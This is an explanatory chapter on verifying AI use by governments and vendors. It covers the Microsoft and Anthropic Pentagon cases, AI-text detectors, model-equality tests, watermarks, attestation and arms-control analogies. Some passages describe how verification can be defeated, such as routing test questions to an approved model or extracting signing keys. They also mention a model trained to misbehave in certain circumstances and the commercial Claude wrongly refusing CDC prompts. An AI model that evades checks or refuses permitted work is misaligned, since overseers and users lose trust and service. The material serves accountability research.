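Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story. It had disabled a set of services to a unit of the defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any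 of the customer's files. The records contained evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

Microsoft probably held most of these records in May. But it is not unusual for a military to store a lot of data abroad, so the storage records alone would hardly have made mass surveillance seem more likely. The Guardian's story named a unit, a country and a type of data, which gave the reviewers particular accounts to check. The metadata from those accounts confirmed the story, since a false one would have been unlikely to match.

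The match is weaker evidence if the two sources overlap. The Guardian's reporters had seen leaked Microsoft documents, so some details in the story and in Microsoft's records may have the same origin. The claim that the files contained phone calls depends on accounts from people who had worked with the files. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and knew things the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

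Those commitments are a different kind of limit from the ones Microsoft listed in May. A cloud company can usually read the files it stores, unless the customer holds the only encryption keys, but Microsoft promises not to do so in this type of investigation. A supplier that says it has no visibility may therefore be unable to look, or may have agreed not to. The difference matters because a court order may override an agreement but can't produce a log that was never kept.

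The unit kept its archive after it lost the service. According to Berger, Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the military's capabilities had not suffered. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. If these reports are right, Microsoft's business records cover only the years before the move, and another supplier would hold the later records.

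In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of the data. A regulator may be able to demand evidence Microsoft chose not to examine.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic disclosed that it can see little of the Pentagon's use of Claude to rebut the charge that it could exert too much control over that use. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Anthropic had refused to drop two contractual bans on using Claude, one for lethal autonomous warfare and the other for mass surveillance of Americans. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military and might disable or secretly alter Claude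 during a war.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once Claude is running in a classified Pentagon system, the company cannot see how people use it and has no technical means to change it or turn it off. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests each model before putting it into service.

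Anthropic had a strong interest in claiming that it could not access the deployed model, so its word alone would be weak evidence. In March Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, and called this "unrebutted", according to the law firm Jones Walker. By August the government had backed away from its claim of a back door, and Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government's concession is strong evidence because the Pentagon runs the networks and had a strong motive to show that a back door existed.

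It does not rule out everything the Pentagon feared, because a developer could train a model to behave badly in certain circumstances and testing might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

Lin's August order also describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. It includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The two limits on use were therefore promises, and Anthropic had no technical way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping them. This fits Amodei's admission in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models in Iran.

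If the Pentagon has kept the risk scores, an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for them by name. The scores would not show that Claude had influenced a decision, but investigators could use them to choose which prompts to read. A supplier that cannot see how its software is used may still know exactly what records the software creates.

The commercial version of Claude works differently, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. The record does not suggest that anyone at Anthropic had been reading the agency's prompts. Customers have a reason to tell the supplier about a refusal, but not about a forbidden answer.

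### OpenAI's cloud for the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies, while its own agreement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the lines.

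Under the arrangement, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software around them, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

If this works as described, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. It might notice an officer asking a model to choose targets, or a sudden surge in requests about named Americans. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* is otherwise critical, but it acknowledges that having engineers work alongside the Pentagon arguably gives OpenAI a better view of misuse.

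But violations of the red lines are hard to detect from prompts. Mass surveillance can consist of a million requests that each look like ordinary analysis, so a classifier that examines them one at a time may pass them all. The published contract language bars "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and an addition made on March 2 bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Software cannot tell what a user intends or whether a lawyer has approved a programme.

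Human review is even harder to verify. The contract forbids using the system to take over high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a person's approval. OpenAI's servers would record the model's recommendation, but the approval would happen elsewhere, perhaps in a different program or a conversation. An OpenAI engineer might see the approval, but only if one were in the room.

The company also said that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only arrangement does not allow. This is a good argument for drones that must keep working without a connection, but a weaker one for weapons that stay connected and receive instructions from a remote server.

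Critics' more basic objection was that nobody outside could check any of this. OpenAI published extracts from the contract but not the whole document. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a critic she did not agree that she was obliged to share the wording. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the promised exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but publishing the full text would easily have settled whether the exclusion was there.

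The missing text matters most where OpenAI's powers might conflict with the Pentagon's. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI says it has full control over its safety software. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would take precedence if the software blocked a lawful use. The published extracts don't include an answer. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

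OpenAI's checks are independent of the Pentagon, at least on paper, but not of OpenAI, which has a reason to find no violations because it sells the service. Its claim that it can see enough is therefore less well supported than Anthropic's claim that it could see nothing. Anthropic made its claim under legal challenge, and an opponent with access to the systems failed to contradict it. OpenAI's claim has not faced a comparable public test.

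### Why Anthropic lost anyway

On September 25, 2026, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's central finding was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

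Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas answered the argument about the missing kill switch by pointing to future versions of Claude. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he had raised the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be totally different three months later.

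The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limit the law to subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

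If a vendor wants some oversight of government use, giving up all access to the deployed model does little to protect the vendor from exclusion. Anthropic could not monitor or interrupt its deployed model, but the court upheld its exclusion because of what the company might do to the next model. Almost any developer that keeps improving its models has the same power over future versions.

Keeping more control may not make a vendor safer. Safety software that blocks requests directly denies a function, and the definition also includes extracting data and surveilling a system, so telemetry that the Pentagon had not accepted might count too. OpenAI's position differs because the Pentagon agreed to its arrangement. The majority described Anthropic's offence as refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. On that reasoning, a vendor can have only the oversight that its customer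 agrees to in writing, and it may have to give that up when the customer wants new terms.

Even asking how a customer uses its AI carries a risk for a supplier. One of the Pentagon's stated reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. A supplier with no telemetry can learn about a particular operation only by asking someone or reading the news, and this episode will make other suppliers hesitate to ask.

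The ruling does not rule out records that the customer keeps and the vendor cannot access or alter. If Claude Gov's risk scores went to an inspector general, Anthropic would gain no power over military operations, and the main reason for the designation would not apply. The Pentagon would still have to agree to this arrangement, or Congress would have to require it.

The decision may not be final, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In August, Lin had struck down a separate designation as illegal retaliation for the company's speech, but that case involved a different law with a narrower definition of risk. Neither ruling concerns a private customer like Calder, whose vendor can require any monitoring its customers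 will accept.

Governments can also avoid the problem by changing how they buy AI. Berger suggested that security agencies might stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if those companies began cutting them off. An agency that moves its work from a hosted service to its own servers also leaves the supplier without records of that work.

### What a supplier may tell the public

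An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw the Pentagon cross a red line would have to report it through the same official channels as other cleared insiders, and could not safely go to the press. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The public would then learn that the contract had ended, but might not learn why.

Commercial secrecy leaves the supplier more choice about what to reveal. Smith confirmed the location of the storage and the use of AI services but did not name Unit 8200, say how much the unit had stored or list the services Microsoft had disabled. In August Microsoft had promised to publish the review's factual findings once it was complete. Microsoft's May statement listed the systems the first review had not covered. Without that list, readers might have taken "no evidence" to apply to the military's own servers.

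Lawsuits have revealed details that suppliers would otherwise have had little reason to publish. The public knows about Claude Gov's risk scores because Anthropic had to prove in court what it could not do. OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon, so no judge has needed to read its contract in open court.

The patient can consent to the release of her own medical information, but she cannot waive a confidentiality agreement between Calder and its vendor. A subpoena can override the agreement if she sends it to the right company before the logs are deleted. The vendor could publish which of its services keep logs, what the logs contain and how long it stores them, which would help her without disclosing anything about her case.

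## Traces in documents and tests of which model was used

The patient may never see the vendor's logs, but she already has Calder's letter. Text from a language model can contain traces of its origin, and a reader can look for them without anyone's permission. Outsiders found such traces in two government reports in 2025, and the firm responsible for one of them later confirmed that it had used a language model.

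### Invented references and leftover markers

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood illness, which had more than 500 references. On May 29 NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist.

The news site's reporters had searched for the titles, opened the journal issues cited in the footnotes, followed the links and contacted the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety listed under her name. A search for the exact title of a paper on asthma drugs found only the MAHA report itself. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counted differently, finding four nonexistent papers and three that the report misrepresented.

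Language models produce references by predicting plausible text, so a fake reference often combines a real researcher, a real journal and a correct format. But people garble citations too. The asthma reference resembled a real 2017 article with the same first author, so on its own it could have been a human mistake. Several invented references in one document are harder to explain as human error.

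The Washington Post found stronger evidence the same day, in a story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. Some links contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users had seen in the program's output. Suppose 5% of authors who take references from ChatGPT leave this marker, and one in 10,000 other authors produces one (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 500. Most ChatGPT users would still leave no marker, so a document without one is hardly any evidence that its authors avoided ChatGPT.

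The marker shows that someone copied at least those links from ChatGPT, but not who did so or whether ChatGPT wrote any of the report's text. The Post also found at least 37 repeated footnotes and 21 dead links, which are much weaker evidence of AI use because careless people also produce them.

The White House removed one marker from the online file that afternoon and another in the evening, so checking the Post's finding later required an older copy. Its press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero. The department publicly mentioned "minor citation and formatting errors" but did not say whether anyone had used AI. The June 2 letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025) to the department relied on press reports about the citations, so it is not independent evidence.

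The corrections give some evidence of how much AI influenced the conclusions. The commission replaced the fake sources and kept most of the conclusions. It deleted an estimate that doctors overprescribe asthma drugs in 25 to 40% of mild cases, but still wrote that there was evidence of overprescription. AI may therefore have supplied the estimate, but the commission evidently did not depend on the fake paper for its view that the drugs are overprescribed.

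In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte admitted how false references got into its report on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, told news outlets that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025).

On August 22, 2025, a reporter sent the Australian government a list of errors, according to correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed.

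Deloitte explained the errors on September 2 in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance released under freedom of information law. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to complete citations and shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had caused the citation errors.

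Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department the cause. The department disputed this, saying nobody had mentioned AI as the reason, and asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of A$97,587. According to the Australian Greens party's press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded that amount.

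The department published a corrected report on October 3 that disclosed the use of AI. But Deloitte described this disclosure in its covering letter as a record of the agreed work on computer code, and its list of changes did not mention a disclosure about the citations. Someone comparing the two versions could learn that Deloitte had used AI, but might connect that use with the wrong task.

Deloitte's account of human review also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. On October 14 Deloitte (2025) apologized and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The later account is more credible because it was more embarrassing for Deloitte. Fixing the text also took more than one attempt, as the department's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists a further corrected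 version in February 2026.

The Australian case shows that invented references can be a reliable clue, and in November Fortune (2025) reported similar suspicions about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. But readers find only careless cases this way, because an author who checks each reference and deletes stray markers leaves no such traces.

### Judging a single document

A *detector* is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written documents it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written documents it flags.

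Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and AI wrote 5% of an agency's documents. Out of 10,000 documents, 500 are AI-written, and the detector flags 400 of them. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 that people wrote. About 81% of the 495 flagged documents are therefore AI-written.

If AI wrote only 1% of the documents, the same detector would flag 80 AI-written ones and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 80 in both cases, but an accuser often doesn't know what share of the documents AI wrote.

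Detectors' error rates also depend on the language and length of the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on documents of known origin and found that one, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English. Detectors are weakest on short texts, and the researchers excluded web pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The one-sentence explanation in Calder's letter would be too short to assess.

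Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues used a commercial version of the detector Pangram to check error rates, but they did not count it as a separate measurement alongside the open version because the two versions' errors were too closely related.

A detector's flag can have serious consequences for an individual author. In October 2026 the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote. A flag can justify asking an author for drafts or notes, which are better evidence than a second detector score.

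### Estimating the share in a collection

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written, because the errors can be corrected on average even when nobody knows which documents they affect. The detector flags some AI-written documents correctly and some human-written ones by mistake:

flagged rate = AI share × sensitivity + (1 − AI share) × false-positive rate

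Solving for the AI share gives:

AI share = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the detector in the example flags 12% of a collection, the estimated share written by AI is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 14%. This estimate is reliable only if the error rates are known. If the true sensitivity on these documents were 60%, the same 12% would imply a share of about 19%. False positives matter most when AI use is rare. If the detector flags 2% of a collection, the estimated share is a little over 1% with a false-positive rate of 1%, but zero with a rate of 2%.

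Running a detector on documents written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 shows how often it gives false positives. Hardly anyone used a chatbot to write before then, so nearly everything the detector flags is a mistake.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of sentences in a collection that a language model wrote or substantially changed, without classifying individual documents. For company press releases on the Newswire service, the estimate rose from 2 or 3% before ChatGPT to 24% in late 2023 and stayed there until September 2024. For press releases from United Nations country teams, it reached 10% in the third quarter of 2023 and almost 14% a year later.

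These estimates could be too high or too low. When Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures with a known AI share, it overestimated the share in UN releases by about three percentage points. Subtracting that error would put the UN figure closer to 11%. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so they suggest treating their results as a lower bound. The levelling off after 2023 could mean that adoption had slowed or that newer models had become harder to detect.

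Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. To check for false positives, they looked at 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. Pangram had flagged five of these, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If that rate holds for all the newspapers, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were false alarms.

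That assumption is optimistic, because the opinion pieces came from three national papers and most of the articles came from smaller ones. Pangram's maker also employs several of the paper's authors. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 98% of sampled articles labelled human but only 78% of those labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the detectors treating mixed texts differently. Even so, false alarms could hardly account for most of the 9.1%.

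In a sample of 200 flagged newspaper articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI. If about 96% of articles with AI text carry no disclosure, and articles without AI text never carry one, the lack of a disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, so it is almost no evidence that an article is free of AI text.

A flag also does not identify who used the AI. In one Calexico Chronicle article, Pangram labelled the reporter's own writing as human, but a quotation appeared to be AI-generated. Somebody had probably supplied it to the reporter. A government report could similarly contain AI-generated text from contractors or lobbyists.

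Visokay and colleagues produced the broadest estimate so far, using a sample of 5.1 million web pages. After correcting for false positives and false negatives separately for different kinds of page, they estimated that nearly a quarter of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 5.8% for .gov pages.

Their figures imply that about 1.8% of .gov pages already contained such text in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. That estimate probably still contains some error, so the increase of four percentage points since then is a safer measure of what chatbots added.

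### Applying detectors to governments

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) proposes using AI-text detectors to track which parts of a state have adopted AI. It reports the results of running one detector, Pangram, on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources, and compares 2021 with 2024 to 2026. The economist Armen Alchian similarly inferred a secret from public data in 1954, when he worked out from share prices that the hydrogen bomb used lithium.

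All ten sources showed almost no AI writing in 2021. By early 2026, four showed a statistically significant amount. The average document from China's internet regulator was 13% AI text, and the average essay in the US Army journal *Military Review* was 10%. Federal Register documents that mentioned AI and news releases from the White House science office showed no sign of AI writing.

The result for the science office means little because the sample contained only five of its releases from 2026. If one release in ten contained AI text, even a perfect detector would find none in a random sample of five about 59% of the time. The absence of detected AI text in the Federal Register is much more informative because that sample contained 86 documents.

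Comparing the two countries is difficult because there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works on Chinese, and because the sources publish different kinds of text. Pangram also helped fund the study, but the documents are public, so anyone can repeat it with another detector.

Researchers can apply the method to bodies that US rules exempt from listing their AI uses, including the Defense Department. But serving officers and defence researchers write most of the essays in *Military Review*. The score suggests that some of them use AI to write essays, but it is weak evidence about whether the Army uses AI to plan operations. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend treating a rising score as a reason to investigate further, for instance through interviews or procurement records. They also warn that publishing scores could lead to false accusations and encourage agencies to hide their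 use of AI.

### Testing which model is answering

A detector may show that AI wrote a text without identifying the model. Atkinson and O'Bryan say the most important improvement their method needs is the ability to reliably identify particular models. Knowing the model would show, for example, whether a ministry relies on foreign AI.

Identification is easier for someone who can question the system directly. A regulator might want to confirm that Calder is running the program it submitted for approval and not a cheaper substitute. The available tests need different kinds of access:

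| Test | What the tester needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a reference model | Many answers from the system and a trusted copy of the model | Recognizing test questions and sending them to the approved model |
| Fingerprinting with chosen questions | A few answers and a library of known models | Instructions or filters that change how the model answers |
| Comparing weights for a common origin | Both models' weights | Withholding the weights, or disguising them through extensive changes |
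| Comparing answers for a common origin | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Heavy retraining |
| Looking for a watermark | A long enough text and usually the developer's secret key | Rewriting or translating the text, or using a model without a watermark |

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers. The tester repeatedly puts the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do.

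To find out whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and measures the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. This gives a 5% false-alarm rate, so a regulator who tested twenty honest insurers would wrongly suspect one on average.

With about ten answers per question, the best test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. When it was tried on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from the original model's. These differences don't prove cheating, because the test can also detect when a provider compresses a model to save memory, adds a watermark or changes a setting.

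Substitution has since become a concern with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) first used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that asks a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. LLMmap's developers had reported that it could tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. The study then ran the equality test on three of the services.

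The two methods broadly agreed. One service sold access to what it called GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from the official ones for both models. A service that passes could still substitute models on other questions or at other times, and the researchers caution that a pass does not certify it.

None of this helps the patient unless a court or regulator gives her expert a way to query Calder's system. The expert would also need to know which version of the program assessed her request, because a test in December cannot identify a model that Calder replaced in June.

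### Testing whether one model derives from another

Organizations often build their own model by further training one that someone else released. An agency that describes a system as its own may therefore have inherited faults from that earlier model or broken the terms of its licence.

A model's weights start as random numbers, and further training usually changes a finished model's weights only slightly. Two models with a common ancestor therefore have weights that match more closely than they would by chance. In 2025 Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang used this to test all 210 pairs among 21 models with public weights, and correctly identified every related pair. Their method calculates how often models with independent starting points would look equally similar, so a tester can choose the false-alarm rate.

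Less careful comparisons lead to disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported that the weights of a Huawei model, Pangu Pro, closely resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied building Pangu Pro on another company's model. A similarity score cannot settle such a dispute unless the tester also shows how similar unrelated models of the same design are.

If a model's weights are secret, a tester can compare its answers with another model's. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, also in 2025, tested whether two models were related by checking if they continued the same text in the same way more often than unrelated models did. Of the pairs the test identified as related, 90 to 95% were, and it found 80 to 90% of all related pairs. The largest models they tested had four billion weights, far fewer than leading systems have. Even a correct result would show only what Calder's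 model was built from, not whether that model processed the patient's request.

### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. In a well-known 2023 design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before it picks each new token. It then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens to detect the watermark.

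Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones. The probability of getting 140 or more by chance is about one in 130 million. Short texts are much less conclusive. A 20-token sentence with 14 green tokens has the same proportion, but chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

A watermark in a long text is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, and it also identifies the developer. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID, which it tested on nearly 20 million answers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but had not decided whether to release it. The company had found it accurate after light paraphrasing but easy to get around by translating the text or having another model reword it.

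The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a text was written without AI, since the author could have used a model that doesn't add one. An organization that runs openly released weights on its own machines can leave out the watermarking step. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable by machine, but it exempts military and national security systems from this requirement.

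### Signed records

The tests described so far are meant to reconstruct what happened from a system's output. An organization could instead create evidence as it works, using hashes and *digital signatures*. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

Suppose Calder's regulator required this. Calder would compute a hash of the program's weights and deposit it with the regulator. Whenever the program assessed a request, the server would create and sign a record containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the patient's file, the program's answer, the time and a serial number. The patient's lawyer could later hash the patient's file, compare the result with the hash in the record and check the signature. A match with a valid signature would be very strong evidence that the program was used, and the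 regulator would not need to see the weights.

However, Calder controls the server, which could run one model and sign the hash of another. *Remote attestation* addresses this problem by having a chip sign a statement of which software is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that loads. A verifier then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together with this key. The random number prevents Calder from reusing an old statement, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

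The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software. This software checks the weights before loading them, creates a new key for signing answers, and keeps the key in protected memory. A signature made with this key links an answer to both the approved software and the approved weights.

Parts of this already work. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service uses attestation, so an iPhone sends a request to a server only if the server proves it is running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple designed the system to prove something favourable to itself, and it controls both the phones and the servers.

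An unwilling organization can undermine the scheme much more easily. Calder would have to buy suitable chips, keep the records and hand them over. Missing serial numbers would reveal deleted records, but not a second program that ran on an ordinary computer and never signed anything. The owner of a server can also tamper with it physically. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD protections. An owner with such a key could forge the chip's statements.

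Signed records are therefore most useful to an organization that wants to prove which model it used, or to a regulator that can also inspect the premises. An inspector might also rerun a sample of the computations as a check, and armies could keep sealed records of their decisions for later examination. Both would also require the organization's consent or a legal power to compel its cooperation.

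### When the text and the decision come apart

A doctor at Calder could study the patient's scans for an hour, refuse the operation and then ask ChatGPT to write the letter explaining why. A detector might correctly flag the letter even though AI had no effect on the refusal. Or a program could reject the request and Calder could send a standard letter that an employee wrote in 2015, which would pass every test for AI writing.

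Many of the systems that matter most produce no prose for outsiders to examine. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, and Maven recommends sites to attack. ChatGPT wrote explanations for the humanities grants, but they came out only through legal discovery.

Signed records would provide more direct evidence of the decision, but like any log of a model's run, they would end with the program's answer. Only a full decision record would also cover what the doctor saw and did.

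Tests of which model is running have a more basic problem, because secret organizations do not let outsiders query their systems. The US military publishes some text that a detector can analyze, such as the essays in *Military Review*, but not the target files in which Maven's recommendations would appear.

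## Arms-control inspection applied to AI

Secretive organizations sometimes let outsiders, even rivals, inspect them. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases until 2020 and counted the warheads on missiles they had chosen. Several researchers have asked how much of this practice would carry over to AI.

### How treaties verify

Most arms-control treaties start with *declarations*, in which each state reports what it has and where. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year. Even a false declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check, and any undeclared missile they find is a violation.

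States also watch each other from outside using *national technical means*, their own tools such as satellites and signals intelligence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan visits, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

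*On-site inspection* can catch what satellites miss. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and analysed the dust. Plutonium changes predictably as it ages, and the samples indicated that North Korea had separated some at least three times. American satellite photographs then pointed inspectors to a disguised waste store. When the agency asked to inspect it, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dust and the photographs together made a stronger case than either would have made alone.

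*Managed access* is inspection under rules that let the inspected party shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host covered them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, although no member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. In such an inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may also log off its computers, which would defeat an inspection of AI.

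The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets inspectors interview staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. Under those conditions, an engineer can explain what a pipe is for but is unlikely to report a crime.

### The price of being inspected

Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection must reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For some weapons no level of access meets both conditions, so states make no deal even if both sides would prefer one.

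The fear that inspections will be used for spying can be reasonable. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States had bombed some of those services a few weeks before these reports.

The trade-off between verification and security would be severe for military AI. To show that officers really review a program's recommendations, an army might have to reveal what its sensors can see, how it ranks targets and how long a decision takes. An enemy could use this information to hide its forces or strike first.

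Inspectors watching a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need to know that it is real, but any measurement detailed enough to prove this could reveal the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to ease this trade-off by comparing the warhead with one that inspectors already trust, for example because they picked it from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through.

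Normally these counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to about 1,000. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host preloads 700 there. A real warhead therefore produces a reading of about 1,000 everywhere, and the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through at that same point produces a reading of 1,150, and the excess of 150 is far more than chance variation of about 32 would explain.

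The host could try to cheat by preparing a set of detectors to match a fake warhead, so the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which goes behind the one being tested. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the trusted warhead and reveals the cheating. Over five rounds, the host has a 3% chance of cheating undetected.

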